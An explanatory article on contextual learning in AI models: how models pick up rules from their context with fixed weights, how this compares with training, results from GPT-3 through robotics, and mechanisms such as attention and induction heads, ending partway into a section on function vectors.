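# Contextual learning in AI systems and the capabilities it might enable

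## What is contextual learning, and how does it differ from training?

Contextual learning is the ability of an artificial intelligence model to pick up a task, a rule or a set of facts from material it is given, while the model itself stays unchanged. It is best known from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models acquire their general abilities in training, a long and costly process that ends before the public uses them. Contextual learning happens during use, without further training, and its effects last only as long as the model can still draw on the material.

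Suppose someone invents a card game called Tollgate and writes its rules on one page. A player must answer a black card with a red one and a red card with a black one. The higher card wins the round, but once anyone has played a seven, the lower card wins until another seven appears. The inventor pastes the page into a chat with a language model and describes a position. A seven came out two rounds ago, the opponent has just led the ten of spades, and the inventor holds the four of hearts, the queen of diamonds and the two of clubs. A capable model recommends the four of hearts, because the two of clubs is the wrong colour and the queen, which would win in most familiar games, loses here. The model learned the rules from the page, since Tollgate did not exist when it was trained.

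The next day the inventor opens a new chat and asks about the same hand without pasting the page. The model no longer has the rules, so it can either ask for them or guess from the card games in its training data. If it guesses, it may well recommend the queen.

### Weights, tokens and the context window

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end and runs the computation again, until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. The result depends on the network's weights, numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot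 Learners*, has 175 billion weights.

Training sets a model's weights, which start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the prediction error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller dataset that developers choose for a particular task or domain. They then freeze the weights and release the model. Praising an answer in a chat doesn't change the weights, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, points out. For now this works as a safeguard, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that changed with every piece of feedback.

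The context, however, varies from one use to the next. It consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents, and whatever the model has already written of its answer. The network processes it through attention, an operation that lets each token draw information from earlier ones, and more from some than from others. When the model is about to name a card, attention lets it draw on the sentence about sevens many lines above. The weights that control attention are fixed, like the rest.

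The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory", separate from the data on which the model trained. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or about five pages at Anthropic's rate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a window of one million tokens, or about 2,500 pages. Every turn of a conversation uses more tokens, so a long session eventually nears the limit. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the long context with a shorter summary. Compaction can lose information. If the summary left out the rule about sevens, the model would start to recommend high cards again, and nothing in its weights would correct the mistake.

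Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid c)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the output $y$ in the context $c$. For a network of a given design, experience can affect later behaviour only through $\theta$ or $c$, as Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) observe in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* Training changes $\theta$, while contextual learning leaves $\theta$ fixed and works only through $c$. In the Tollgate example, $c$ included the page of rules on the first day but not on the second, and $\theta$ was the same on both days, so the model did not retain the rules. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones.

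### In-context learning and context learning

Researchers have two names for the ability, with slightly different meanings. The older one, in-context learning, comes from Brown and colleagues. In 2020, the standard way to make a language model good at a task was to fine-tune it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and to repeat this for each new task. Brown and colleagues observed that people usually need only a short instruction or a couple of examples. They described what a language model does as two loops. In the outer loop, pretraining, the model develops a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which they called in-context learning, the model uses those skills within a single stretch of text to adapt to whatever task the text presents.

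They also sorted prompts by the number of demonstrations, or worked input-output pairs. A few-shot prompt contains several, typically between 10 and 100 in their tests, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. For Tollgate, a few-shot prompt might list twenty finished rounds with the winner of each, followed by a twenty-first for the model to complete. The model would have to work out the rule about sevens from the examples. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) argue that this works even for patterns absent from training. Brown and colleagues, however, meant their terms to stay neutral on whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it saw in pretraining.

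The number of demonstrations in a prompt is an awkward measure of how much there is to learn from it. The page of Tollgate rules contains no finished rounds, so it counts as a zero-shot prompt, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) does not consider zero-shot prompting to be learning in the traditional sense. Yet the page contains all the rules of the game. A set of twenty translated words, by contrast, counts as few-shot, although it may only show the model that the task is translation, which it could already do.

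Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team at the technology company Tencent and Fudan University, coined "context learning" for cases like the rule page. In their view, research on in-context learning mostly concerns task formats or simple rules of thumb that a model can pick up from a few examples. Much real work depends on information that was not in any model's pretraining data, such as the manual for a new product or a set of fresh measurements. They define context learning as acquiring such new knowledge from a complex context and applying it. The model does this with reasoning abilities it already has.

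Their benchmark, CL-bench, applies this definition. Domain experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Some contexts are invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the rules of a new game. Others alter real material or draw on obscure and very recent sources. The inputs average 10,400 tokens, or roughly 26 pages, and about half of the tasks belong to sequences in which later tasks build on earlier solutions. When the team ran the tasks without the contexts, the success rate fell below 1%. Any test of contextual learning needs this kind of control, because a model can sometimes answer correctly without using the context. A correct move in Tollgate, for example, is evidence of learning only if the model does badly without the page.

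Other researchers have adopted the term, including Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. The boundary between the two senses is not sharp. Brown and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after a single definition, which already requires learning a small amount of new knowledge from the context. The later term refers to learning a larger amount of more complicated material, with a stricter check that the answer was not already in the weights. Neither definition assumes a different mechanism inside the network.

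Behrouz and colleagues instead widen the older term, in-context learning, to mean the ability of any model, whatever its design, to adapt to and learn from a given context. They treat pretraining as a case of it, with the entire training corpus as the context. This suits a theory that aims to unify the two processes, but it removes the distinction that the card game illustrates. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a still broader definition that includes statistical models that fit their parameters to each patient or group. The "contextual bandit" of machine learning is a different concept, a decision problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action based on some side information and sees only that action's reward.

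From here on, "contextual learning" means any learning from material in a model's context, such as examples, instructions or documents, while the weights stay fixed. "In-context learning" and "context learning" keep their narrower meanings.

### Fine-tuning, continual learning, retrieval and test-time training

Fine-tuning could also teach a model Tollgate. A developer would collect thousands of positions, label each with the right card and train the model on them. The model could then play in every later session without being given the rules. This takes data and computation, and it poses some risk to the model's other abilities, since they all depend on the same weights. Developers can limit the damage with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. If the inventor decides that eights should reverse the order instead of sevens,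 contextual learning requires editing one line of the rules, while fine-tuning requires new data and another round of training.

Continual learning aims to build up knowledge over time without losing what was learned before. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, in which a model trains on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier ones, and must keep its total error low across all the tasks so far. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which weight changes that help with the newest task worsen performance on older ones. For example, a model trained on Tollgate and then on bridge might play bridge well but no longer be able to play Tollgate competently.

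Continual learning usually means that a model's weights change as a result of its deployment, as in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for growing competence as the world changes, by any means, including text and tools outside the model. For Hou and colleagues, a deployed system learns continually if it writes what it has taken in to a lasting store, inside or outside the network, that affects its later behaviour. Contextual learning alone does not meet this definition, because each new session starts from nothing, but it can if the system keeps a file of saved notes.

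Such notes are why many chat products seem to remember their users. Transformer describes how Claude keeps information from past chats in a separate database and consults it when needed, as it would an attached file. This is a form of retrieval, in which software searches stored documents or notes and copies the relevant parts into the context. If the inventor's chat product had saved the Tollgate page and retrieved it the next day, the model would have recommended the four of hearts again. Retrieval selects what enters the context, and the model then needs contextual learning to play correctly.

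Prompt engineering and context engineering are also part of the preparation. Prompt engineering means wording instructions well, for example by telling the model to check the colour of a card before its rank. Context engineering is the broader job of finding, selecting, ordering and trimming all the material given to the model. Dou and colleagues object that this work has concentrated on what to provide and has neglected whether models can learn from it. A model may be given the right rules in the right place and still choose the wrong card. They add that benchmarks in which a model has to search for its own information seldom show whether it failed to find the right material or failed to learn from it.

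Test-time training is the closest to contextual learning because it also happens during use, but it changes the model's weights. In *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), for instance, researchers at ByteDance and Peking University update one block of weights in each of a network's layers as text comes in and keep the rest fixed. Test-time training began as a way to adapt a model to inputs unlike its training data. Some newer versions aim to replace the context, so that the model could process the Tollgate page, adjust some weights, and keep playing after the page was gone. According to *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026), this is much harder because the altered weights must preserve the content faithfully. Methods that report good results usually depend on special training beforehand for the kind of task being tested, so it is unclear how general they are. Most methods, Mirtaheri and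 colleagues note, adapt to one input or task and then reset, while a few recent systems keep the updated weights throughout a deployment.

| Method | What changes | When | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All the weights | Before release | For the life of the model |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, or a small added set | Usually before release; later for special uses | Until further training overwrites it |
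| Continual learning (usual sense) | The weights, repeatedly | As new data or tasks arrive | Indefinitely, if the model avoids forgetting |
| Test-time training | Some of the weights | During use | Often one input or task; in some systems, longer |
| Retrieval | Which text is in the context | Before or during an answer | The store persists; the copied text lasts as long as the context |
| Prompt and context engineering | The wording, choice and order of the context | Before an answer and between steps | As long as the text stays in the context |
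| Contextual learning | The model's behaviour, with no change to its weights | During use | Until the material leaves the context |

The methods also differ in the resources they use and how easily people can inspect them. Hou and colleagues describe three layers in which a system can hold what it has learned. Weights give the most stable recall but take the most resources to change. An external store is easy to write to, but its contents help only when the system retrieves them. The context window is the quickest to fill and empty. What the system has learned becomes easier to inspect with each layer outward from the weights. Anyone can read, correct or delete the Tollgate page, whereas a rule that fine-tuning has spread over billions of weights is very hard to find, let alone edit. However, the page takes up room in the context window that other material could use, and the model has to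 process it again in every session where it is used.

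## Why is it considered a significant step?

Until 2020, giving a language model a new skill normally meant changing its weights. GPT-3 showed that a page of text in the prompt was often enough. Researchers had been building networks that learn with fixed weights since at least 2001, but only for narrow families of problems chosen in advance. GPT-3 picked up dozens of language tasks from its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token.

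### One dataset and one model per task

By 2019 developers no longer trained a new network from scratch for each task. They took one already pretrained on general text, such as Google's BERT, and fine-tuned a copy for each use. The same network design could serve different tasks, but each task still needed its own labelled data. On SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tests, a standard BERT model learned from about 125,000 labelled examples and a stronger version from 630,000. One leading system for translating Romanian into English used 608,000 labelled examples on top of its pretraining. A company that wanted translation, question answering and grammar correction needed three datasets and three models.

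Besides the expense, Brown and colleagues objected that a large labelled dataset is hard to collect for many useful tasks, such as critiquing a short story or giving examples of an abstract idea. A very large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can also learn shortcuts. If most of the false statements in a training set contain the word "not", the model can score well by looking for that word, but it will then do badly on statements from elsewhere. A fine-tuned model could therefore match people on a benchmark and still be much worse than them at the underlying task.

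### Early networks that learned to learn

Meta-learning means training a system to become good at learning. *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), by Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell, gave an early demonstration using a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state forward. Each training sequence came from a different mathematical function. At each step, the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and had to predict the answer to the new input. Training adjusted the network's weights over many functions. After the researchers froze the weights, the network could still learn new functions from a few dozen examples, because its internal state changed as the examples came in.

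Adam Santoro and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same idea to handwriting in *Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2016). Their network could write to and read from an external memory. In each episode it saw characters from five classes. The researchers reshuffled the labels between episodes, so the network had to learn which label went with which character within the episode and could not store the pairings in its weights. The network labeled a character class correctly 82.8% of the time on its second appearance and 98.1% of the time by its tenth.

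In the same year Yan Duan, John Schulman and colleagues extended the approach to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Their method, *RL²* (2016), used a slow, conventional learning algorithm to train a recurrent network over many tasks. The network kept its internal state between attempts at a task, and it learned quickly by updating that state. On small problems, such as choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, it performed nearly as well as algorithms that theorists had designed for those problems.

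These teams all trained networks on many small learning problems, and the networks could then solve new problems of the same kind. Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-3 was similar because it also learned from a broad range of tasks and then adapted quickly. But GPT-3's tasks were implicit in its training text rather than laid out by anyone. For example, a web page that lists English words beside their French equivalents is a small translation exercise.

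### What GPT-3 did

OpenAI had already tried prompting in place of fine-tuning with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, but the results were far behind those of fine-tuning. It answered only 4% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions benchmark correctly. Brown and colleagues suspected that size would help, so they trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each. For each benchmark, they put randomly chosen demonstrations from its training set in the prompt and left the weights unchanged.

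| Benchmark | No demonstrations | One | Several | Best trained systems in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 from memory; 68.0 with document search |
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 from memory; 44.5 with document search |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |

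On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat a system that could search 21 million documents, even though GPT-3 had no access to documents. It also led in translating French into English, as measured by BLEU, which scores how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. That lead means less, since Brown and colleagues suspected that stronger systems existed than the ones they had found. GPT-3 clearly lost on Natural Questions and in translating English into French.

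Results on SuperGLUE were similarly mixed. With 32 demonstrations per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, against 69.0 for the fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. On one of the eight tests, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning could still give higher accuracy, but GPT-3 needed only 256 labelled examples for the whole suite, while BERT had needed roughly 500 times as many. Part of the cost had moved from labelling to pretraining, because GPT-3 was a far larger network and OpenAI had spent far more on pretraining it.

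Across the 42 benchmarks that measure accuracy, scores rose steadily with model size when the models were given only an instruction, and faster when they were also given several demonstrations. In one benchmark, LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, and a few fill-in-the-blank examples make it clear that the answer is a single word. Those examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's from 76.2% to 86.4%. On multiple-choice analogies from the old SAT college entrance exam, demonstrations raised GPT-3's score from 53.7% to 65.2%, above the 57% average of college applicants, but did not produce similar gains in the smaller models.

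Most of these benchmarks test things that GPT-3 could have absorbed from its training text, so Brown and colleagues also made up tasks that were unlikely to be in it. In one task, they scattered random punctuation and spaces between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one demonstration and 67% with a hundred. The task is hard for a language model because a token usually covers most of a word, so the model has to work out the letters inside it. Accuracy on words written backwards stayed below 1% regardless of the number of demonstrations.

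In the test with invented words, the prompt began with a worked example that defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal and used the word in a human-written sentence. GPT-3 then wrote the next five sentences. Told that a "Burringo" is a car with very fast acceleration, it wrote about one that the narrator's father drives to work. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it described people who "screeghed at each other" and then went out for ice cream, inventing an oddly spelled past tense. The five sentences illustrate the ability but are too few to measure it, though the researchers had GPT-3 generate them in one sitting and discarded none.

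### What changed in practice

The most visible consequence was that one model could do many tasks. As the software developer Simon Willison observed in a 2025 blog post, a single large model can now summarise, translate and label parts of speech, tasks that each used to have a dedicated model. It can also switch between them without notice. Brown and colleagues wanted systems that could do a sum in the middle of a long conversation, as people do, and a collection of separately fine-tuned models handles that badly.

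Adapting a model also became quick, since someone who needs a new behaviour can write a prompt and see the result within seconds. This opened the work to people who could not train a model, such as the inventor of Tollgate. GPT-3 itself was expensive and inconvenient to run, though, so at first people saved on training but paid more for each answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift of emphasis across the field since then, from learning during training towards learning during use.

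Researchers were most interested in the fact that nobody had programmed in-context learning into GPT-3. OpenAI changed little between GPT-2 and GPT-3 apart from scale, and trained both to predict the next token. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* called the outcome surprising, since the behaviour was mostly absent in the smaller model. However, Brown and colleagues had thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve with size, and they built GPT-3 to find out. The result encouraged the view that more scale would bring more abilities that developers had not individually designed.

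It was unclear from the start how much of this counts as learning. Brown and colleagues placed their tasks on a spectrum from recognising a familiar exercise to acquiring a skill from scratch, with translation near one end and scrambled or invented words near the other. Min and colleagues (2022) added to the doubt. According to the summary in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026), they found that models rely mostly on the format of the demonstrations and the set of possible answers, and much less on which answer goes with which input. On this reading, a few-shot prompt works rather like a search query that finds a skill already stored in the weights.

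The first two advantages remain even if the sceptics are right, because a model that finds the right skill in seconds is useful wherever the skill came from. The third would be less remarkable, because a model that only recognises tasks can't go beyond what its pretraining contained, however good the prompt.

### Video

If the ability comes from prediction at large scale, and not from something peculiar to language, it should also appear in models trained on other material. Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 offers a partial test. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) gave it an image and a written instruction and used the video it generated as the answer to a vision problem. Veo 3 could pick out objects, detect edges, edit images and simulate the use of tools, although DeepMind had not explicitly trained it for any of these. The researchers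 evaluated 18,384 generated videos, judging 62 tasks qualitatively and scoring 7 against benchmarks. Veo 3 did much better than its predecessor, Veo 2, and narrowed the gap to specialised models, leaving it roughly where GPT-3 stood against fine-tuned systems in 2020.

Veo 3 received no demonstrations in this work, so the result is stronger evidence that one model can serve many tasks than that video models learn from examples. In *Video In-context Learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the second claim directly. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue unlabeled video clips, then supplied a demonstration clip followed by the opening of a different scene. The model inferred what was happening in the demonstration and carried it over to the new scene. If the demonstration showed a hand pushing a cup, for example, a good continuation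 would show a hand pushing whatever stood on the new table. As with GPT-3, the researchers did no fine-tuning for the tasks they tested.

Learning a procedure from an instructional video has taken more deliberate effort, because the ability did not come from scale alone. *Demo-ICL* (2026) first fine-tuned a model on millions of image and video samples, including footage of people carrying out everyday procedures, and then trained it further to prefer answers that made good use of a demonstration.

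### Tables and reinforcement learning

Some of the clearest successes outside text come from models trained to learn from context, in the tradition of Hochreiter and Santoro. TabPFN makes predictions from tables, such as a hospital's records of which patients recovered. The usual approach is to fit a new statistical model to each table and spend hours tuning it. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues instead trained TabPFN, a single transformer, on millions of artificial tables that they generated from random cause-and-effect relationships. TabPFN takes the whole labelled table and the rows to predict as context, and makes its predictions without any change to its weights.

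On tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest alternatives tuned for four hours. The sceptical account of GPT-3 does not fit TabPFN well, because a network trained only on artificial tables cannot have stored the facts in a real one. It learned a general method of finding patterns in tables, which is of no use for anything else.

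*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), by Michael Laskin, Luyu Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, showed that a transformer can learn to improve at new tasks by imitating a reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers ran an ordinary algorithm on many simple tasks, recorded its whole history on each, and trained the transformer to predict the next action in these histories. Because the algorithm's play got better over time, the transformer could predict its actions well only by reproducing the improvement. On new tasks, with its weights frozen, the transformer explored and used the rewards it received to do better from one attempt to the next, and it needed less experience than the original algorithm. This worked only when the context was long enough to span several attempts, because the current attempt alone gives the model no record of progress to continue.

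DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team applied the RL² approach at a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, trained in simulated three-dimensional worlds whose rules and goals could combine into more than 10<sup>40</sup> tasks. A curriculum kept choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. On tasks it had never seen, AdA experimented, worked out the rules and adapted about as quickly as human players. It could also take a first-person demonstration as a prompt. These agents show that a model can improve through trial and error with fixed weights, though the tasks were small or simulated and the agents were trained specifically for this ability.

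### Robots

Robotics still relied on a separate dataset for each task. Teaching a robot a moderately complex job could take tens to hundreds of hours of recorded examples and a round of fine-tuning. Researchers had long wanted to teach robots by showing them what to do instead, and some systems could learn this way for limited sets of tasks. In April 2026, *Cortex 2.0* (2026), on robots in industrial use, still treated learning from a demonstration video as a future goal. In June, *Behavior Prompting Policy* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that performs new tasks after a single human demonstration. In August, two companies reported results on a wider range of tasks.

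Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that takes in video and other sensor data and controls a robot's movements. Its context holds 30 seconds of data. The company placed one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in that context, usually recorded by a person using hand-held grippers, and the robot immediately attempted the task. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on five minutes of data per task, with ten small updates to the weights, raised this to 83%. When the context held separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money from it, the robot did one after the other, adding connecting movements that neither demonstration contained.

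Generalist AI had not trained the model for any of this, which makes GEN-1.5 the closest parallel to GPT-3 among the robot results. The skills it picked up from context were more brittle than those from fine-tuning. The company did not choose its test tasks by how much they differed from the pretraining data, so it is hard to tell how new they were to the model. Generalist AI describes such fast adaptation as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Sceptics say something very similar about few-shot prompting in text.

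Skild AI instead trained its model specifically to learn from context. In 2025 it released LocoFormer, a walking controller that receives no information about the robot body it controls and adapts as its experience accumulates in the context. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* applies the idea to handling objects. During pretraining, S1 learned each task only from a demonstration, which might show a different scene, camera angle or body, so it had to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. To test the effect, the company trained a second model with the same data and computing resources, but gave it written instructions instead of demonstrations.

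With only 1,000 hours of training data, the model given written instructions scored 53% on familiar tasks, and the model prompted with demonstrations scored 43%. With 100,000 hours, on tasks that neither model had trained on, the model given written instructions scored 9% and the demonstration-prompted model scored 66%. The company estimates that the model given written instructions needed fine-tuning on about 380 demonstrations of the new task to match that 66%. With 2,000 it reached 86%, so fine-tuning still gives better results if enough data is collected. In one trial, staff started filming a person potting a plant at 9:16 p.m., and the robot began the same job at 9:27.

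These percentages are averages over individual steps, and people stepped in after failures so that the later steps could still count. Completing a long task unaided is much harder. If every step succeeded independently two times in three, the robot would complete a ten-step task less than 2% of the time. The evidence that the tasks were new to the model is stronger for S1 than for GEN-1.5. S1's training included no plant potting or pancake cooking, yet the robot dug a hole in the soil and flipped a pancake after one video of each job. Performance held up when the company changed the setup from the demonstration by moving objects or replacing them with similar ones. It fell significantly only when the new layout required the robot to switch arms for half of the actions.

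General-purpose models can also use demonstrations to control robots, with less consistent results. In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra operated real robots and, without a demonstration, failed all three attempts to pick up a towel and all three to pick up a notebook. With one video of a person doing the task, it succeeded in two out of three attempts at each. It failed all three attempts to unplug and reinsert a plug after watching a video of another robot doing it, but succeeded in two out of three when the prompt also included that robot's recorded actions. Three attempts per condition can show that a demonstration sometimes helps, but not how often. A different team, Zhang et al. (2026), cited in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, found that a single demonstration gave no overall improvement when language models controlled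 a robot directly. One possible reason is that most methods show the model the whole demonstration once, at the beginning, although the model makes tens to hundreds of decisions during a task and only a small part of the demonstration is relevant to each one.

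## How can a network learn while its weights stay fixed?

A network with frozen weights can learn from a prompt if training has given it weights that compute an answer from whatever examples or rules the prompt contains. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line works in a similar way, because its formulas never change but the slope it calculates depends on the figures someone types in. Nobody wrote the network's computation, so researchers have had to look for it inside trained networks or prove what such networks could compute. They have found a circuit that copies patterns, a compact internal representation of a task, and a way for successive layers to fit a line to data. A more general theorem shows that any context has the same effect as a temporary change to the weights. Most of these results depend on attention.

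### Attention, step by step

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 entries. At first the vector encodes little more than the token itself, and each layer then adds to it. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Each head has its own four weight matrices, three of which convert every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. A token's query encodes what to match, its key encodes what queries from other tokens can match, and its value encodes the information that a match passes along. To update the current token, the head goes through four steps.

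1. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token so far, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The total is a score, which is high when the query and the key point in similar directions.
2. It turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, using a function called softmax, which raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total.
3. It multiplies each token's value by that token's share and adds up the results.
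4. It multiplies this sum by the fourth matrix and adds the outcome to the current token's vector.

Let $q_j$ be the query of the current token, $k_i$ and $v_i$ the key and value of token $i$, and $P$ the fourth matrix. The head then adds

$$P \sum_i s_{ij}\, v_i, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_j \cdot k_i}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_j \cdot k_m}}$$

Suppose a model is about to name a card in Tollgate, and only three tokens matter. The word "seven" has a score of 2 and the other two have scores of 0. Softmax turns these scores into shares of 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. If the tokens' values were the single numbers 10, 2 and 4, the weighted sum would be about 8.5, most of it from "seven". Training fixes the matrices a head uses to match tokens, but a different context would produce different matches, and therefore different shares and a different sum.

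A layer contains several heads in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector on its own. GPT-J, an open 6-billion-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads in all. Every head and MLP adds its output to the same running vector, so a head in a late layer can use what a head in an early layer added. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

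### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) investigates the induction head, the best-understood example of two heads working together. The induction head completes repeated patterns. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the circuit makes B more likely.

Suppose a model reads the name Tollgate as two tokens, "Toll" and "gate", and the name has appeared once on the inventor's page. When the model reaches "Toll" a second time, the circuit works as follows.

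1. In an early layer, a previous-token head has already copied into each token's vector some information about the token just before it. The vector of the first "gate" therefore also encodes that "Toll" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "Toll". It builds its keys from the information that the previous-token head wrote, so each earlier token's key encodes that token's predecessor. The best match is the first "gate", because its predecessor was "Toll".
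3. The induction head gives "gate" most of the share, takes its value and raises the probability that "gate" comes next.

The circuit needs two layers because the match falls on the token after the earlier "Toll". A single ordinary head can compare the current "Toll" with the earlier one, but it has no information about what preceded each token. Some models solve this differently. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of an early head that finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, which the induction head then shifts forward by one.

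The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared next to each other in the training data. Olsson and colleagues used this to identify induction heads. They fed models a sequence of random tokens, so that knowledge of English could not help, and then repeated the sequence. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and also raised that token's probability.

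#### Do they produce in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models, most of them at many points during training. They used a broader measure of in-context learning than few-shot performance, comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. The gap reflects how much the model uses the additional text.

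For most models the gap opened abruptly. Early in training it was less than 0.15 nats (a logarithmic unit of prediction error), which means that a model typically gave the correct token less than about 1.2 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap rose to about 0.4 nats, or about 1.5 times as much probability, and stayed there regardless of model size. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which for the large models fell within the first 1 or 2% of training. Models with a single layer never developed induction heads and never showed much of a gap.

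During the window, a model became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. It became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time that name followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before and the model now gave it more probability. A circuit that copies patterns would produce both changes.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the window might be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads and other useful circuits possible. They also had snapshots of the largest models from only 15 points in training. They therefore ran two kinds of intervention.

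In one intervention, Olsson and colleagues changed the network so that every head's key combined information from a token and its predecessor, which gives a single layer what it needs for the matching step. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In the other intervention, they removed heads from trained models and measured the damage, over 50,000 times in total. In small models built from attention layers alone, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. The removals were harder to interpret in small models with MLPs, where attention and the MLPs may contribute jointly, and the researchers did not run them on their full-scale models. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for the smallest models, but only as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context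 learning in large ones.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the removal test to three somewhat larger models, which were learning to predict synthetic token sequences. With every induction head switched off, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other, randomly chosen heads had little or no effect. Induction heads are a circuit for recurring sequences, so they should matter most on a task made of such sequences.

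#### Beyond literal copying

Some induction heads do more than repeat text. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found a head that followed a sentence across English, French and German, attending at each point to the earlier version's counterpart of the upcoming word. Another head handled an invented classification task in which each line held two words and a number from 0 to 3: a month and an animal took 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. When the model was about to produce the number for a new line, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to another type. It also passed the random-token test, so the same head did both literal and looser matching.

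Olsson and colleagues described this as completing a pattern by analogy with its nearest neighbour. If earlier layers have given "April" and "June" similar vectors, a head that matches vectors will use a line about an April fish to complete a line about a June lion. This would explain a good deal of few-shot prompting, in which the earlier examples resemble the new case and the answer is one of the labels already shown. Olsson and colleagues could not trace this looser matching through the network's weights, because nobody had a good method for analysing layers with MLPs. The explanation also explains little when the answer can't be copied. The Tollgate page contains no finished rounds for a head to match, so the model has to work out the winning card from the rules.

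### Function vectors

Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a good model continues with "late". It can't have copied the word, which appears nowhere in the prompt, so the network must somehow represent that the task is to give the opposite. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that for many simple tasks, a single vector could represent the task, and that they could move this vector from one prompt to another.

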